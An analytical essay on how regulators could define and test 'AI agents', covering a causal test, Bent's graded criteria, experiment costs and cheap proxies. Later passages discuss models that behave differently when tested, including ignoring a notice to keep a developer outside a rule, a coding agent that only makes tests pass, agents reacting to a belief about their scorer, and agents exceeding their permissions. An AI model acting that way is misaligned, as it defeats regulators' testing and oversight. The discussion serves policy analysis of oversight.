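A program might run every hour, using a model to label new invoices and a tool to file them, and then receive a confirmation. Such a program has a loop, tools and feedback. But if someone rearranged the folders so that every label sent invoices to the wrong department, and told the model, the model might keep labelling them exactly as before. In that case, the program fails the causal test.

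The model inside the refund workflow does not run in a loop, since it calls no tools and never receives a result. It could still pass the formal test of agency if it marked broken kettles as late deliveries once only late deliveries led to refunds.

Osmond and Jego could reply that they want to identify systems that can do damage, whatever philosophers call them. Looking for a loop with write access to live software is sensible for that purpose. But such a loop is then a proxy for risk, and the refund workflow shows that software can pay out a lot of money without one.

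### Bent's minimum requirements

Bent worries that "agent" has become too vague to be useful, which two researchers had already warned about in 1995. The proposed remedy combines a threshold with a scale. To be an agent at all, a system has to meet three requirements:

- It can change its environment in a meaningful, lasting and measurable way.
- It pursues goals through planning and action over several steps, and adapts the goals to its environment.
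- It keeps a record of the state of its environment, which persists between interactions and influences its decisions.

Bent then grades each qualifying system on environmental interaction, goals, consistency over time, learning and autonomy. Each property has a threshold, an intermediate and an advanced level. Bent classifies a standard robot vacuum cleaner as an agent, with intermediate grades for consistency and autonomy and the lowest grade for the other properties. Simple chatbots and basic classifiers do not qualify. Recommenders and language models with tools are borderline, and Bent says two systems with similar architectures can be classified differently.

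Combining minimum requirements with grades suits a statute better than a scale alone, because the requirements determine which systems are covered and the grades could determine how strict the duties are. This structure also isn't limited to language models. It would exclude the refund workflow, because programmers planned its steps.

Some of the wording would cause problems, though. A company could wipe the coding agent's notes after every job and argue that nothing persists between interactions. If the developer deletes the test environment after each run, the same agent arguably makes no lasting changes there, so it might count as an agent when deployed but not during testing. Bent also requires adaptive goals "rather than having fixed optimization targets". The causal test requires only that behaviour adapts, which a system can do very well while pursuing a fixed goal. Even Bent's example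 of a vacuum cleaner fits the requirement poorly, because it has one objective, cleaning.

The grades are qualitative, and Bent leaves quantitative tests to future research. An inspector would still have to decide where "intermediate" ends.

### Could a regulator apply a formal criterion?

To run the causal test, a regulator needs more than documents. It needs a working copy of the product and of the systems the product acts on, and permission to change what the product's tools do. Looking for goals inside the model, as Arghal and colleagues did, also requires access to the model's internal activity. EU law lets the AI Office request access to general-purpose models and evaluate them, but its model evaluation unit has only a few dozen staff and could hardly do this for every product.

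The number of experiments is another obstacle. Kenton and colleagues' full procedure looks for each causal arrow by fixing all the other variables and changing one. With *n* ordinary variables, each with its own mechanism, there are 2*n* variables altogether. If each has only two settings, trying every combination takes

$$2n\times 2^{2n-1}$$

experiments. The mouse on the ice has three ordinary variables, which gives 192. A product described by ten would need more than ten million, and each experiment would take many runs because a language model's behaviour is partly random. These are upper limits. The procedure can stop looking for an arrow once it finds one, and Kenton and colleagues mention more efficient methods. A regulator who already suspects a particular decision and outcome could use the much shorter test for a single pair.

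The shorter test depends on choosing the right pair, and Kenton and colleagues' procedure starts from variables that someone has already chosen. They advise choosing variables that the tester can clearly measure and change, which is hard when the actions are text. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, point out that a language-model agent's actions are often implicit in what it writes, so the set of possible actions is difficult to define. The coding agent could delete a customer table by typing a command, or by writing a script that deletes it later, and a tester has to recognise both as the same action. Pona and colleagues propose comparing high-level features of actions instead of individual words, which should help, but someone still has to choose the features.

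The number of agents identified also depends on how detailed the graph is. In a common design for reinforcement learning, a component called the actor chooses actions using predictions from another, the critic, which is trained to predict rewards accurately. Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies two agents in a detailed graph of this design and one in a coarser graph. They also note that someone could plausibly draw the detailed graph, fail to recognise the actor as an agent, and wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings. A company allowed to draw its own graph might deliberately misclassify the actor in this way.

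In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard raise the related problem that the same behaviour can fit several goals. A mouse heading for the cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. The coding agent's goal could be to repair the fault or only to make the automatic tests pass. A tester can separate these two by arranging for the tests to pass while the software is still broken, and watching whether the agent stops. But it is always possible to distinguish between goals more finely. Rajcic and Søgaard add that the calculations quickly become unmanageable when several agents respond to one another, since each agent's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. A regulator can leave open whether goal-directedness is objective, but only if the rule names the outcomes that matter, such as changes to customers' accounts.

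A model may also behave differently when tested. The causal test is especially vulnerable to this because the system has to know that its actions now have different effects. A capable model might suspect a test if it read in a shop's documentation that "release" and "preview" had swapped places, because such a notice would be unusual. The agents at OpenAI had already changed their behaviour because of a mistaken belief about their scorer.

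If a model ignored the notice to keep its developer outside a rule on agents, it would be adapting to the consequences of its behaviour, which is what the test is meant to detect. But the tester would see no change. Passing the test is therefore much better evidence that a model is an agent than failing it is that a model isn't. A regulator could reasonably use the test to bring a disputed product within a rule, but not to exempt one.

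### Cheap proxies and when they fail

Defenders of operational definitions can reply that rules usually rely on a proxy for the trait that matters. A minimum driving age is a proxy for maturity, and a police officer can check a driver's date of birth at the roadside. For agents, an inspector can check whether a system has write access, whether the model or a programmer chooses the next step, and whether the system tries something else when a tool fails. The third check, which involves making a tool fail, is the closest to the causal test and might take an afternoon.

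A proxy can be wrong about some products and still be worth using if its mistakes are less of a burden than the experiments would be. But it stops working when companies can easily change the proxy without changing the trait it stands for. California's June text had this flaw, because a developer could remove most of a model's randomness with one setting. Approval prompts and memory between jobs are just as easy to change. Write access is harder to manipulate, since a coding agent that can't change any files is much less useful to its customers.

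A proxy can also fail without anyone trying to evade it. The criterion "contains a generative model" might work well until a company builds a capable agent without one. A list of permissions describes what an ordinary program can do, but a skilled hacking agent could exceed those permissions if the software enforcing them has flaws. In both cases the definition would stay the same while the systems it missed became more dangerous.

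Some rules don't need a proxy for agency. Legislators worried about wrong refunds can cover any software that sends money, as the shop did when it capped refunds for each order. Agency matters more when they worry that a system will find a way around such a cap.

Regulators could use formal criteria to check their proxies. A regulator might run the short causal test on 20 products a year, including ten that fall just outside its definition. If most of those ten adapted when their actions had new effects, the regulator would have good reason to widen the definition. This would require access to only a handful of companies' systems.
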